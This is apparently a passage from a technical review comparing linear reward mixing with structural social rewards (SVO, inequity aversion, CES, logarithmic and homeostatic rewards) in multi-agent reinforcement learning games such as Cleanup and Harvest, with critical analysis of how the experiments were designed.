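Uniform altruists earned the most reward in HarvestPatch, but most of it went to a few agents. Each agent was trained to prefer that the others get the reward, and the groups settled into a division of labour in which most agents did the work and a few specialised in collecting. A structural reward therefore doesn't guarantee equal outcomes. In Cleanup, the mixed populations with a mean of 75° earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists and shared the reward much more evenly.

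McKee and colleagues attribute the improvement to diversity. Median returns were significantly higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. (These medians are far too small to match the collective returns, so they are probably on another scale.) However, the comparison pools populations with different mean angles, and the only mean that both kinds share is 45°. At 45°, the mixed populations earned slightly more in HarvestPatch, with a large spread between runs, and both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup. There were no uniform populations at 60° or 75°, so the success of the mixed populations at 75° could be due to their average angle rather than their diversity.

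The choice of κ adds to the uncertainty because McKee and colleagues tuned it on uniform altruists and used the same values for every other population. Those values may not have suited agents with lower angles.

Within the successful populations, an agent's angle predicted its behaviour. McKee and colleagues examined one mixed population per game, each with a mean angle of 75°, over 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher angles more often left the last apple in a patch and stayed further from other agents. In Cleanup, agents with higher angles cleaned more and went to the river while they could still see apples to eat.

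The best angle depends on the game. In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (2023), mixed populations did best with a mean angle of 15° in Harvest and 75° in Cleanup. Agents with social intrinsic rewards did no better in that study than agents with non-social ones, so some of the gain from an added reward may come from better exploration. Neither study compared the angle penalty with a weighted sum.

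### Different weights for different agents

A population of agents can be diverse without an angle penalty. Some agents can put a high weight on others' rewards and some a low weight, while each agent's reward is still a fixed-weight sum. If diversity is what helps, such a population might do just as well.

In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo, McKee and colleagues (2023) trained agents on the weighted sum with cos θ and sin θ, although the abstract describes SVO as a target distribution of rewards. In the two-player games, the four agents had angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, which correspond to w = −0.37, 0, 0.63 and 0.79. Each agent walked around a map collecting resources that stood for cooperation or defection. When two agents met, they received rewards based on what they had collected and the payoffs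 of a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt.

The Prisoner's Dilemma had T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The one-shot thresholds for these payoffs are 0.2 against a defector and 0.4 against a cooperator, so the agents at −15° and 0° should always defect and the other two should always cooperate. Consistent with this, Madhushani and colleagues found only unconditional strategies in this game. In the Stag Hunt (T = 2, R = 4, P = 2, S = 0), none of the four weights removes the dilemma, but they change how likely an agent's partner must be to cooperate before the agent should cooperate too. By the same theory, the minimum probability is 68% for the agent at −15° and 11% for the agent at 75°.

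In all three games, agents with different angles collected different mixtures of resources, and those with higher angles cooperated more. By contrast, four selfish agents trained in the same way all collected similar mixtures. Angles also affected behavior in the five-agent game Externality Mushrooms, where agents with low angles ate the mushrooms that rewarded only themselves and agents with high angles ate more of those that rewarded others.

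Madhushani and colleagues then trained selfish learners against these fixed agents and tested the learners with unfamiliar partners. In the Stag Hunt, the learners tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. They had no social reward, so this behavior came entirely from training with a range of partners. Scores in each test ran from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. Training with diverse partners instead of selfish ones raised the average score from 0.856 to 0.876 in the Stag Hunt, but lowered it from 0.745 to 0.696 in Chicken and from 0.777 to 0.738 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

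Unequal weights can also come from a social network. Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, gave each agent its own reward plus the rewards of selected neighbours. They call this a structurally dependent outcome transformation, but "structurally" refers to the network. The network and the weights stay fixed in their experiments, so the method is linear mixing with a different set of weights for each agent.

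The experiments compared three rules for selecting neighbours: all direct neighbours, only those in the same triangle of mutually connected agents, or only those on a shortest path to the best-placed agent in the network. The networks had 5, 7, 9 or 20 agents. In a five-agent star, where one hub connects to four outer agents, the hub counts all five rewards equally under the first rule (w = 0.8). Each outer agent counts only its own reward and the hub's (w = 0.5). In Cleanup, the hub became a full-time cleaner in all five training runs.

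Under the triangle rule, agents outside a triangle had w = 0 and never cleaned. In a five-agent network with one triangle, the triangle's members each had w = 2/3 and split into full-time cleaners and full-time harvesters, though which agents took which job varied between runs. Under the third rule, the best-placed agent harvested and the others cleaned for it.

In Harvest, the agents with the most neighbours often fined others the most and collected the fewest apples. Gao and Ventresca interpret the fines as protecting the neighbours' apples. If they are right, agents trained on a positively weighted sum of their own and others' rewards can also learn to police others, so policing alone is not evidence that an agent is averse to earning less than others.

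Both studies show that unequal weights are enough to make agents take on different roles, but neither shows that linear mixers can match the best mixed populations of McKee and colleagues, which combined a high return in Cleanup with an equality of 0.87. Gao and Ventresca compared their networks with a group of selfish agents, and the cleaners in those networks ate hardly any apples. Madhushani and colleagues did not use Cleanup. A direct test would compare populations of linear mixers with varied weights to populations with varied target angles.

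### When equal rewards are the wrong target

Inequity aversion and a 45° target both treat a gap in rewards as a sign that someone is exploiting someone else. Demir and colleagues show how this goes wrong when agents differ in what they can earn. In one of their examples, two prisoners face a Prisoner's Dilemma with years in prison as negative rewards. Prisoner j has a previous conviction and gets five extra years whatever happens:

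| | j cooperates | j defects |
|---|---|---|
| i cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| i defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Prisoner j gets a lower payoff than i in every cell, even when j defects and i cooperates. If α is j's aversion to being behind, then when i cooperates, j's utility is −6 − 5α from cooperating and −5 − 2α from defecting. Defecting is better at every α, and its advantage grows as α rises because j can narrow the gap only by hurting i.

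Under linear mixing, the extra years don't change the thresholds, because they are constant. Both prisoners prefer to cooperate whenever w is above 1/3, with or without the conviction.

Demir and colleagues change the structural rewards in three ways. First, they rescale each agent's fading total so that its lowest value so far becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Agents then compare how well others are doing relative to their own range. In the example, this makes both prisoners' payoffs for mutual cooperation 0.67. Second, they give a stronger social penalty to agents with more influence on the environment. Third, agents no longer need to see everyone's rewards at all times. They get current values from the agents they can see, and use those agents' most recent estimates for the rest.

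One drawback of rescaling is that it can make a history of being exploited look the same as a low capacity to earn. An agent that has only ever earned small rewards can score 1 just after eating a single apple.

The experiments used Coins with two agents and Harvest with ten. In one version of each game, some agents earned 0.5 per item and others 1.5. In Coins, the reward formulas performed as follows:

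- Selfish agents collected coins of both colours and ended with an average return of zero.
- Inequity aversion helped somewhat, but the high-reward agent in particular kept taking the other's coins. SVO helped only a little.
- With the changes, inequity-averse agents collected only their own coins, and SVO agents mostly did.

In Harvest, low-reward agents with ordinary inequity aversion were penalised so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, which left the remaining apples to the high-reward agents. Low-reward agents with ordinary SVO used the beam mainly on high-reward agents, removing each one they hit from the game for 25 steps. The changes got the low-reward agents participating again and ended the targeting.

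Demir and colleagues also tested agents with different abilities. Some Harvest agents had a wider beam, and one agent in Coins could take the other's coin to make only its own coins appear for 25 steps. The changed rewards again led to more cooperative policies than the original rewards did, and they reduced the differences between types of agent in Harvest.

Linear mixing would handle some of these cases less easily than the prisoners' extra years. In the unequal version of Coins, when the high-reward agent takes the other's coin, it earns 1.5 and the other agent loses 1. The group gains 0.5, the same as if the low-reward agent had picked up its own coin. Assuming the owner would otherwise collect the coin, a linear mixer in the high-reward role is indifferent at w = 1/2 and takes the coin at any lower weight. In the low-reward role, it leaves the other's coins alone at any weight above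 0.1. In Harvest, the group's total rises most when high-reward agents eat the available apples, so linear mixers that count everyone equally might also leave the low-reward agents with little.

These predictions remain untested because the baselines were selfish agents and the original forms of inequity aversion and SVO, with no linear mixer. The experiments are good evidence that comparing raw rewards can backfire, and that a better structural reward avoids some of the damage. They don't show whether agents needed a structural reward.

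### Logarithmic rewards in Cleanup

Xu and colleagues trained agents on a weighted sum, but with only one weight. They put seven agents in Cleanup and compared the sum of all agents' expected returns with the sum of the logarithms of those returns. Episodes lasted only 100 steps, so an agent that started near the orchard had an advantage over one that started near the river.

With the logarithmic reward, the group ate about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, spread fairly evenly across all seven agents. With the plain sum, the group's total levelled off at about 40. Only two agents learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing, and the Gini coefficient was close to 0.8 (an equality of about 0.2).

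In theory, the plain sum should do at least as well on the total number of apples, since that is the quantity being maximised, so the gap must come from learning. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the weak link between an agent's actions and its reward under the plain sum. They say that dividing each agent's contribution by its expected return, as the logarithmic reward does, greatly reduces the influence of others' rewards on the update. Lowering w would also reduce that influence, without requiring a logarithmic reward.

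They varied the weight only for the logarithmic reward. With seven agents, their α = 1 corresponds to w = 6/7, or about 0.86, when applied to a plain sum. The logarithmic agents did best at α = 0.7 and worst at α = 1, the one setting used for the plain sum. At α = 0.2 they harvested less, apparently because they were too selfish to coordinate on cleaning. (These results come from the more stable of two learning algorithms. The other gave noisy results, with the best at α = 0.5.)

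Other experiments suggest that the plain sum would also have done better with a lower weight. In Willis and colleagues' seven-agent Cleanup experiments, linear mixers did better at about w = 0.75 (α = 0.5 in Xu and colleagues' notation) than on the full team reward.

The experiment has other limits, several of which Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Training lasted only 300,000 steps. They have no proof that the algorithm converges, and in their preferred version they put the logarithmic objective into a standard update rule without showing that the rule's guarantees still hold. They also note that seven agents were too few to make apples truly scarce, and suggest testing the plain sum with newer algorithms. The logarithmic reward did much better than one weighted sum that performed poorly. Running the plain sum at α = 0.5 and 0.7 as well would show how much of that difference comes from the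 logarithm.

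## Experiments that compare both kinds of reward in the same game

Two studies trained linear mixers alongside agents with a structural reward, using the same game and learning algorithm for both. Wei and colleagues used CES rewards as the structural reward, and Mohamed and colleagues used inequity aversion. In both studies, the form of the reward had its clearest effect on how agents divided the work and the apples. Its effect on how much they produced varied with the game and the size of the group.

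### CES rewards in two-agent Cleanup

In a paper posted in July 2026 but formatted for a 2022 conference, Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. They compared four rewards, with ten runs of 50,000 episodes each. Selfish agents kept their own reward. Shared-reward agents each received the average of the two agents' rewards, which is linear mixing with w = 0.5. A third group used the inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues, and a fourth used a CES reward with w = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2.

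An agent counted as a cleaner if it used the cleaning beam at least 50 times per 1,000-step episode on average.

| Reward | Runs with two cleaners | Total reward per step | Equality of reward | Cleaning actions per step | Equality of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Shared (w = 0.5) | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
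| Selfish | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0 |

Both equality columns run from 0, where one agent has or does everything, to 1. (The formula given earlier in this reference divides by the number of agents, so for two agents it cannot fall below 0.5.)

With the shared reward, one agent did all the cleaning in every run and the other ate almost all the apples. These pairs cleaned nearly as often as the CES pairs but earned about 40% less. The averages in the table imply that the agent that ate less got roughly 5 apples per episode under the shared reward, 20 when both agents were selfish, and 120 under the CES reward. Sharing rewards therefore raised the pair's total above that of selfish agents, but the cleaner ate fewer apples than a selfish cleaner did.

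Every selfish pair also included one agent that cleaned. The two-agent game therefore resembles Chicken more than a Prisoner's Dilemma. No apples grow if neither agent cleans, so an agent whose partner doesn't clean does better by cleaning than by waiting.

The shared-reward agents did badly even on their own reward, which was the average of both rewards. Each got only 0.09 per step from the behaviour it learned, but would have got about 0.155 from the CES agents' behaviour. Training therefore failed to find behaviour with a higher weighted sum, so the difference in total reward is evidence about learning rather than about which policies are optimal under a weighted sum.

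The comparison also changes several things at once. The CES agents put a weight of 0.7 on the other agent's reward, while the shared-reward agents used 0.5. The inequity-averse agents compared past rewards, while the CES agents used future returns. Wei and colleagues tuned w and ρ for the CES reward but tried only one weight for the shared reward. In the normal version of the game, where the beam always works, both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 runs with the CES reward and 3 of 10 with inequity aversion. Ten runs each are too few to tell that difference from chance. Again, no shared-reward run had two cleaners.

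### Changing ρ at a fixed weight

A second experiment is a better test of the reward's form. Wei and colleagues lowered ρ from 1, where the agents are linear mixers, to −0.2, and kept the weight (w = 0.7), algorithm and timing the same. They again did ten runs per setting.

As ρ fell, the amount of cleaning hardly changed, but the agents shared both the cleaning and the apples more equally. Linear mixing with w = 0.7 was enough to get the river cleaned, and the structural part of the reward made the agents share the job. This fits the earlier argument that a weighted sum does not penalize fixed roles.

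Wei and colleagues discuss this experiment in terms of labour and equality, not total reward, so their discussion doesn't show how much a higher weight alone would have narrowed the gap between 0.18 and 0.31.

With ρ fixed at 0.6, raising the weight w from 0.1 also led to more cleaning and a more equal division of it. At very high weights, though, both cleaning and reward were shared much less equally. The CES formula suggests why. With w = 0.9 and ρ = 0.6, an agent would ideally have the other earn 243 times as much as it earns itself, so neither agent is aiming for equal shares. All these agents had a structural reward, so the results don't show how linear mixers divide the work at other weights. Testing a weight slightly below 0.5 would be especially informative, because a linear mixer would then care a great deal about the other agent but still prefer to eat an apple itself.

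In Harvest, the weight w mattered much more than ρ. In a comparison with two agents and a single random seed, CES agents with w = 0.7 and ρ = 0.6 earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for the shared reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity aversion. The baselines peaked early in training and then declined as their agents learned to strip the orchard, while the CES agents kept improving. When Wei and colleagues varied w at ρ = 0.6, the decline occurred at low weights and disappeared at higher ones. When they varied ρ from 1 to −1 in groups of five agents, with w = 0.7, performance did not change significantly. At ρ = −10, where the reward depends almost entirely on the smallest return, performance improved a little, but some of the decline remained.

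ρ has little to correct in Harvest because every agent has the same task, eating apples slowly, and equality was at least 0.88 under all four rewards. An agent needs to value the others' rewards enough to leave apples on the ground, and a weighted sum can give it that incentive.

### Additive and inequity-averse agents with the same information

Mohamed and colleagues, in their study of October 2026, mainly wanted to know whether agents can cooperate without seeing each other's rewards. For comparison, they also trained agents that did see them, and those agents provide a fairly direct test of form. They used Escape Room, Cleanup and Harvest and compared inequity aversion with two other social preferences:

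- The additive preference adds α times the others' average running total to the agent's own reward.
- The weighted SVO preference adds a weighted sum of the agent's own running total and the others' average.

Both of these are linear mixing spread over time. For each preference, Mohamed and colleagues tried several settings on three random seeds, then trained the selected one from scratch on eight new seeds. They selected separately for collective return and Nash welfare.

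The Cleanup results below come from agents that saw the others' true rewards, with settings selected for collective return:

| Group size | Preference | Collective return | Nash welfare | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Additive | 1,010 | 62 | 0 |
| 3 | Inequity aversion | 820 | 265 | 216 |
| 5 | Additive | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| 5 | Inequity aversion | 964 | 178 | 96 |
| 7 | Additive | 2,609 | 80 | 0 |
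| 7 | Inequity aversion | 345 | 41 | 11 |

Groups of additive agents always produced more, but the lowest return in the group was always zero. In the groups of five, the two lowest earners did 96% of the cleaning. Choosing the additive setting to maximize Nash welfare instead raised the lowest return only to 3 and reduced the collective return to 1,159. Weighted SVO gave a similar result, with 1,405 apples and a lowest return of 5. McKee and colleagues describe the same pattern in groups with shared rewards, where some agents take on the work and keep doing it no matter how much the group's membership changes.

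Inequity aversion did much better on welfare in groups of three and five. In groups of seven it hardly beat selfish agents, who collected 313 apples, and even its Nash welfare was lower than that of the additive agents. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the cause. They suggest that in a larger group each agent has more others to fall behind, but that can't be the reason, because the setting selected for seven agents had no penalty for being behind.

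The settings selected for three agents may explain the more equal division. The penalty for being behind was again zero, so an agent acts like a linear mixer towards anyone it is ahead of and ignores anyone it is behind. A cleaner that has fallen behind everyone therefore has a purely selfish reward and a good reason to eat, while an agent that has eaten a lot has a reason to clean. A linear mixer gives others' rewards the same weight whether it is ahead or behind.

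It is less clear that linear mixing *requires* the poorest agent to earn nothing. The additive setting selected for three agents had α = 0.01. An apple enters the running total once and then loses at least 1% of its value per step, so its contributions sum to at most 100 times its initial value. The average reward of the two others therefore counted at most as much as the agent's own, and one teammate's apple at most half as much as one of its own. An agent with that reward gains by eating an apple that a teammate would otherwise have taken, unless the trip to the orchard takes too much time away from cleaning. The same limit applies to the additive agents in groups of seven. Earning nothing for whole episodes may therefore be a behavior learned early in training. In the groups of five, the poorest additive agent's return stopped changing within the first two million of five million steps.

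Mohamed and colleagues also raised the value of an apple from 1 to 2 for two of the five agents, without retuning the preferences. The poorest agent then earned 1 with the additive preference and 117 with inequity aversion. The disadvantaged agents did not stop working or attack others, which Demir and colleagues had found can happen when agents compare raw rewards. Under both preferences, the two advantaged agents ate about as many apples as the others and earned roughly twice the return. The selected inequity penalty was probably too weak to make the others react to the gap.

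### Estimated rewards and a look-ahead

In the most equal groups in the study, agents never saw each other's rewards. Each agent trained a model to predict its own reward from its observation, its action and its next observation. It then applied this model to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate the reward it would have received in their place. Mohamed and colleagues call these estimates self-referenced.

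They also added a look-ahead to correct a flaw in running totals. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor by its past rewards, even though apples are about to grow for it. With the look-ahead, agent i judges agent j by

$$x_{ij} = e_{ij} + \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\gamma\,V_i(o_j').$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is the running total of j's estimated rewards, and $V_i(o_j')$ is the return i would expect from j's next position. The fraction puts the two on the same scale. A constant reward of r per step gives an expected return of r/(1 − γ) and a running total of r/(1 − γλ), and the fraction converts the first into the second.

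In five-agent Cleanup, inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead collected 1,353 apples, about 12% fewer than the additive agents with true rewards, although the 95% intervals overlap (±93 and ±289). Nash welfare was 270 for the inequity-averse agents and 70 for the additive agents. The poorest inequity-averse agent earned 251, while the poorest additive agent earned nothing. Each inequity-averse agent ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

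This comparison changes the form of the reward, the source of the information and the look-ahead at once. A closer comparison gives agents with the additive preference the same estimates and look-ahead. Those agents collected about 1,200 apples and reached a Nash welfare of 97, and the two poorest did 84% of the cleaning. The division of work therefore still differs when only the preference and its tuned settings change.

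In groups of five, the look-ahead doubled the inequity-averse agents' collective return. Mohamed and colleagues think that true rewards exaggerate the lead of an agent that has just eaten. In their tuning runs with true rewards, a strong penalty for being ahead made agents stop eating, so they selected a weak one. But in groups of seven, inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards did about as well without the look-ahead (1,069 apples) as with it (1,006), and both did far better than agents with true rewards (345). The look-ahead can't explain that gain, and the selected penalties also differed.

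The look-ahead also failed completely when agents saw only the 15 × 15 cells around them. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards collected nothing with the look-ahead and 111 apples without it, using the same weights. Adding the look-ahead to inequity-averse agents with true rewards reduced their harvest from 573 apples to zero. The reward estimates were still accurate, correlating at 0.98 or higher with the true rewards, so the error came from valuing another agent's position based on an unfamiliar part of the map. Giving agents a memory raised the harvest only to about 400 apples. Additive agents with true rewards collected about 1,900 under the same restricted view, though the poorest agent still got nothing.

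### Fines in Harvest and the self-scaling control

Inequity aversion did worst in seven-agent Harvest, where agents can fine each other:

| Learner | Collective return | Nash welfare | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 211 | 30 | 28 |
| Self-scaling control | 302 | 42 | 31 |
| Additive, true rewards | 657 | 6 | 1 |
| Weighted SVO, true rewards | 744 | 27 | 3 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | −1,935 | 0 | −771 |
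| Inequity aversion, estimates and look-ahead | 271 | 15 | 0 |

Only fines can push the total so far below zero. Each hit lowers the group's total by 51 points, so a return of −1,935 means at least 38 hits per episode on average. An agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to fine whoever is ahead, and with true rewards it sees every gap. The 95% interval is ±4,576, which suggests that a few very bad runs caused most of the loss.

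Additive rewards could also fail this way. The additive preference with estimated rewards averaged −1,604 at the setting selected for collective return, with an equally wide interval. In groups of nine with true rewards, additive agents ended at −2,268 and inequity-averse agents at −12,818.

Under linear mixing (the additive preference with true rewards), the group learned to let apples regrow, and its collective return was three times that of the selfish agents. The agents did not learn to share the apples, however. One agent collected about 560 of the 657, so Nash welfare fell from 30 to 6.

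The self-scaling control in the table is weighted SVO at an angle of 0°. It adds a fading running total of the agent's own rewards to its reward and uses no information about other agents. Each apple therefore counts again at later steps, which multiplies the value of every apple by about the same amount, except near the end of an episode. This should hardly change which policy is best for the agent, but the control raised the collective return by 43% and had the highest Nash welfare and the highest minimum return of all the learners in this game.

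A social preference changes the size of the reward, so part of any improvement over selfish agents could come from scale alone. In Harvest, inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and a look-ahead collected no more than the control. Additive agents with true rewards collected more than twice as much as the control, so scaling doesn't explain their higher total. Because of the possible effect of scale, Mohamed and colleagues don't treat high Nash welfare in this game as evidence of cooperation.

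### Reward or policy update

All the preferences so far affected learning through the reward. Mohamed and colleagues also tried applying preferences through the policy update. Their algorithm trains a critic, a network that predicts an agent's return. It makes an action more likely if things went better afterwards than the critic predicted, and less likely if they went worse. The size of this difference is the action's score.

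To bring others into the update, each agent applies its own critic and reward model to the other agents' experience and calculates a score for them as well. With the additive preference, the update then uses

$$\Psi_i = q_{ii} + \alpha\,\bar q_{i,-i},$$

where $q_{ii}$ is the agent's own score and $\bar q_{i,-i}$ is the average score it calculates for the others. The reward and the critic stay selfish. An action thus gains credit if the other agents did better than expected after it. (A term that doesn't depend on the agent's action has no effect on the update on average.)

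Whether a preference worked better in the reward or in the update depended on the preference. In five-agent Cleanup, putting the additive preference in the update led to 1,286 apples, a Nash welfare of 214 and a lowest return of 83. When the same estimated rewards were added to the reward instead, the group collected 1,512 apples, but the poorest agent got nothing. Inequity aversion did badly in the update, with 590 apples in Cleanup and a return of 0 in Escape Room at every group size. When the penalty is part of the reward, being ahead lowers the agent's return, so the agent learns to avoid it. In the update, being ahead only moves weight from the agent's own score to the others' scores, which doesn't discourage the agent from getting ahead.

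Even with the additive preference in the update, the two lowest earners did 89% of the cleaning, but they now ate some apples too.

This result is not evidence that a fixed weighted sum of rewards can protect the poorest agent, because the weights in the update change during training. Adding the exact gradients of everyone's returns with constant weights would be the same as linear mixing, but Mohamed and colleagues first divide each score by its standard deviation over a batch of experience. If an agent's own scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the others' scores have a standard deviation of 1, this division makes its own scores count ten times as much relative to theirs as they otherwise would. A cleaner that rarely eats would then learn a lot from each apple, much as it would with Xu and colleagues' logarithmic reward. This may have raised the lowest return, although nobody has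 tested it.

The two entry points also differed in their selected weights and training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the entry point. Group size also mattered. In the update, each agent's influence on the average score shrinks as the group grows. In Escape Room, additive agents of this kind reached 93% of the best possible return with five agents, 69% with ten, and 0% with twelve.

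Two other papers compare individual and collective objectives by changing the update. *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two players and continuous actions. When the players followed the gradient of their summed reward, they reached the best total, but one player's reward rose and fell along the way. Li and colleagues add a correction based on the curvature of the collective objective. With this correction, the players also reached the best total, and that player's reward stayed high.

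Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, introduced the conflict-aware method mentioned earlier. An agent checks whether the gradient of its own return, $g_{\text{ind}}$, conflicts with the gradient of the group's average return, $g_{\text{col}}$. If the two conflict and the agent is doing worse than the group average, it follows its own gradient with the conflicting part removed:

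$$g = g_{\text{ind}} + c\,g_{\text{col}}, \qquad c = -\frac{g_{\text{ind}}\cdot g_{\text{col}}}{\|g_{\text{col}}\|^2}.$$

If an agent is doing better than average, the two gradients swap roles. When the gradients conflict, c is positive, so the update is a weighted sum of the two, with a weight that depends on the conflict. Kim and Sycara prove that each agent's return converges to the group average under certain assumptions, including that conflicts keep recurring.

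That result doesn't put the final policies out of reach of linear mixing. If learning stops because g has become zero, then $g_{\text{ind}} = -c\,g_{\text{col}}$. The gradient of the agent's own return plus c times the group's is then also zero, so a linear mixer with that weight would have no reason to make small changes to the policy either. The method may be useful because it finds suitable weights, which can differ between agents and which a designer would not know in advance. (A zero gradient doesn't guarantee that the policy is the best one for those weights.)

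### Taking turns at the lever

In five-agent Escape Room, when agents saw true rewards, the group with the additive preference and the group with inequity aversion both reached the maximum of 17. In both groups, the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode. Inequity aversion did not make the agents rotate roles because its running totals reset to zero each episode, so an agent that always pulls the lever starts each episode looking no worse off than one that never does.

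Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a ledger of everyone's average return over past episodes. An agent that has been ahead loses part of its gains:

$$u_i = \dots - \kappa\,\text{ahead}_i\,\max(r_i, 0)$$

The dots stand for the reward the agent would otherwise have had. The number $\text{ahead}_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the agent's average lead, and κ sets the strength of the discount. The ledger takes effect only once some agent has averaged more than 2 per episode. When Mohamed and colleagues applied the discount from the start, it penalised the first agent to earn anything, and cooperation never developed.

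The experiment compared matched groups of trained agents that differed only in whether they had the ledger. The lever role counted as shared if every agent made a profit and all of them left through the door about equally often. No run without the ledger met this standard. With the ledger, additive agents (with the preference in the update) shared the role in all eight runs with three agents and in six of eight with five. Inequity-averse agents shared it in all eight runs with five agents and in all eight with seven.

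In this experiment, turn-taking depended on the ledger, which is a structural transformation, whatever the agents' underlying preference. A penalty on inequality within an episode was not enough to produce it.

Groups that shared the lever earned about a quarter less than the best possible return because the agents didn't coordinate. In groups of five, each agent pulled the lever in the first step with a probability of 0.35. If the agents chose independently, exactly three would pull it 18% of the time, which matches the observed rate. Letting agents observe their own standing, or giving them all one accurate ledger, did not recover the loss, because they knew who owed a turn but had no way to agree on who would pull the lever in the current step.

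Mohamed and colleagues also tried 24 versions of the ledger in Cleanup, using the additive preference in the update. No version clearly improved results over the same agents without the ledger, and the strongest versions reduced the harvest without helping the poorest agent.

### Which effects linear mixing reproduces

Linear mixing is enough to make agents work for others' benefit and restrain their own consumption. Additive agents cleaned the river, pulled the lever and let apples regrow. With true rewards, they produced more than inequity-averse agents in Cleanup and Harvest and as much in five-agent Escape Room. In the two-agent Cleanup experiment, however, CES agents earned more than agents with a shared reward, although the weights also differed.

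In both studies, agents divided cleaning and apples evenly when their reward responded to inequality, but the linear mixers did not. The experiment with ρ at a fixed weight is the best evidence that the form of the reward caused the even division. Neither linear mixing nor ordinary inequity aversion produced turn-taking in Escape Room.

The evidence is weaker on whether *any* weighted sum could lead agents to divide the work evenly. Wei and colleagues tested linear mixing only at w = 0.5 and w = 0.7. Mohamed and colleagues had 108 candidate settings for five-agent Cleanup, or about five for each kind of learner, and every agent in a group used the same weights. Gemp and colleagues' D3C agents learned from weighted sums whose weights changed, and they took turns cleaning and eating, so fixed weights might achieve the same.

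The results also depend on training time. When Mohamed and colleagues doubled training to 14 million steps for Harvest agents with memory and a restricted view, the additive agents with true rewards kept improving in both collective return and Nash welfare. At the fairer of these agents' two settings, the poorest agent was better off than the poorest agent in any group that used estimated rewards, including the inequity-averse groups.

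## Experiments that link agents' internal states

Others' outcomes can affect an agent's learning through its internal state, as well as through its reward or policy update. In the homeostatic experiments below, each agent has an energy level to maintain, and the designer makes an agent's own condition worsen when its partner runs low on energy. No agent receives a share of another's reward, but whether this approach differs from linear mixing depends on which quantities the designer adds together.

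### Reward as the reduction of a drive

Homeostasis is the regulation of body variables, such as temperature or blood glucose, within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, use it to define reward. Each internal variable h has a set point, its ideal value, and the animal has a drive D that grows as its state moves away from the set point. Reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces the drive:

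$$r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1})$$

Suppose the variable is energy, the set point is 0 and the drive is the square of the deviation. Food that adds 0.1 energy moves a hungry agent from −0.6 to −0.5, which lowers its drive from 0.36 to 0.25 and gives a reward of 0.11. The same food moves a less hungry agent from −0.2 to −0.1, for a reward of 0.03. An agent already at the set point gets a reward of −0.01, because eating takes it past the set point.

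Keramati and Gutkin prove that if future rewards count for less than immediate ones, the policy with the highest discounted reward also has the lowest discounted sum of drives. Without discounting, the total reward would depend only on the first and last states. An agent could then go hungry for most of an episode and lose no reward, provided it recovered by the end.

### Adding drives and averaging deficits

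Let x be an agent's own energy deficit and y its partner's. A designer can link the two agents by adding their drives,

$$D = (1-w)\,x^2 + w\,y^2,$$

or by averaging their deficits and then applying the drive:

$$D = \big((1-w)\,x + w\,y\big)^2 = (1-w)^2x^2 + w^2y^2 + 2w(1-w)\,xy.$$

The first formula mixes rewards linearly, because the fall in D is (1 − w) times the fall in the agent's own drive plus w times the fall in its partner's, and those two falls are the agents' rewards. The second formula has a cross term, xy, which no weighted sum of x² and y² contains. This term makes the reward for feeding the partner also depend on the agent's own hunger, so the transformation is structural.

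Surprisingly, the structural version is less sensitive to who is hungrier. Suppose an agent with w = 1/3 has a deficit of 0.2, its partner has a deficit of 0.6, and one item of food can reduce either deficit by 0.2:

| | D after eating | D after passing the food | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives added | 0.12 | 0.08 | Pass |
| Deficits averaged | 0.04 | 0.07 | Eat |

Squaring an average doesn't change which of two averages is smaller, so the second agent ranks these outcomes by the weighted sum of deficits. Each unit of hunger counts the same, however large the deficit already is. With w below 1/2, the agent eats whenever it can use all the food, even if its partner is starving. When the drives are added instead, the partner's larger deficit counts for more. An agent with w = 1/3 that could divide a supply of food freely would leave its partner with twice its own deficit. Linear mixing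 can therefore produce sharing at a low weight if the rewards themselves have diminishing returns.

The cross term affects behaviour when outcomes vary over time or by chance. Suppose w = 1/2 and each agent has a deficit of 0.4 on one of two days. If both deficits fall on the same day, the drive totals 0.16 over the two days under either formula. If they fall on different days, the total is still 0.16 when the drives are added but only 0.08 when the deficits are averaged. The averaging agent therefore has a reason to alternate which of them goes hungry, and experimenters could use this to tell the two formulas apart.

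Averaging also has a serious flaw if a state can lie above the set point. An overfed agent at +0.3 and a hungry partner at −0.3 average to zero, so the agent has no drive. Counting only deficits avoids this.

(Keramati and Gutkin's general drive can produce the opposite interaction. It raises the deviations in several needs to a power, adds them and takes a root, so that hunger makes water less rewarding. If the partner's deficit entered as one more need, a hungrier agent would gain less from feeding its partner, whereas averaging makes it gain more.)

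### Observing a partner's hunger and sharing it

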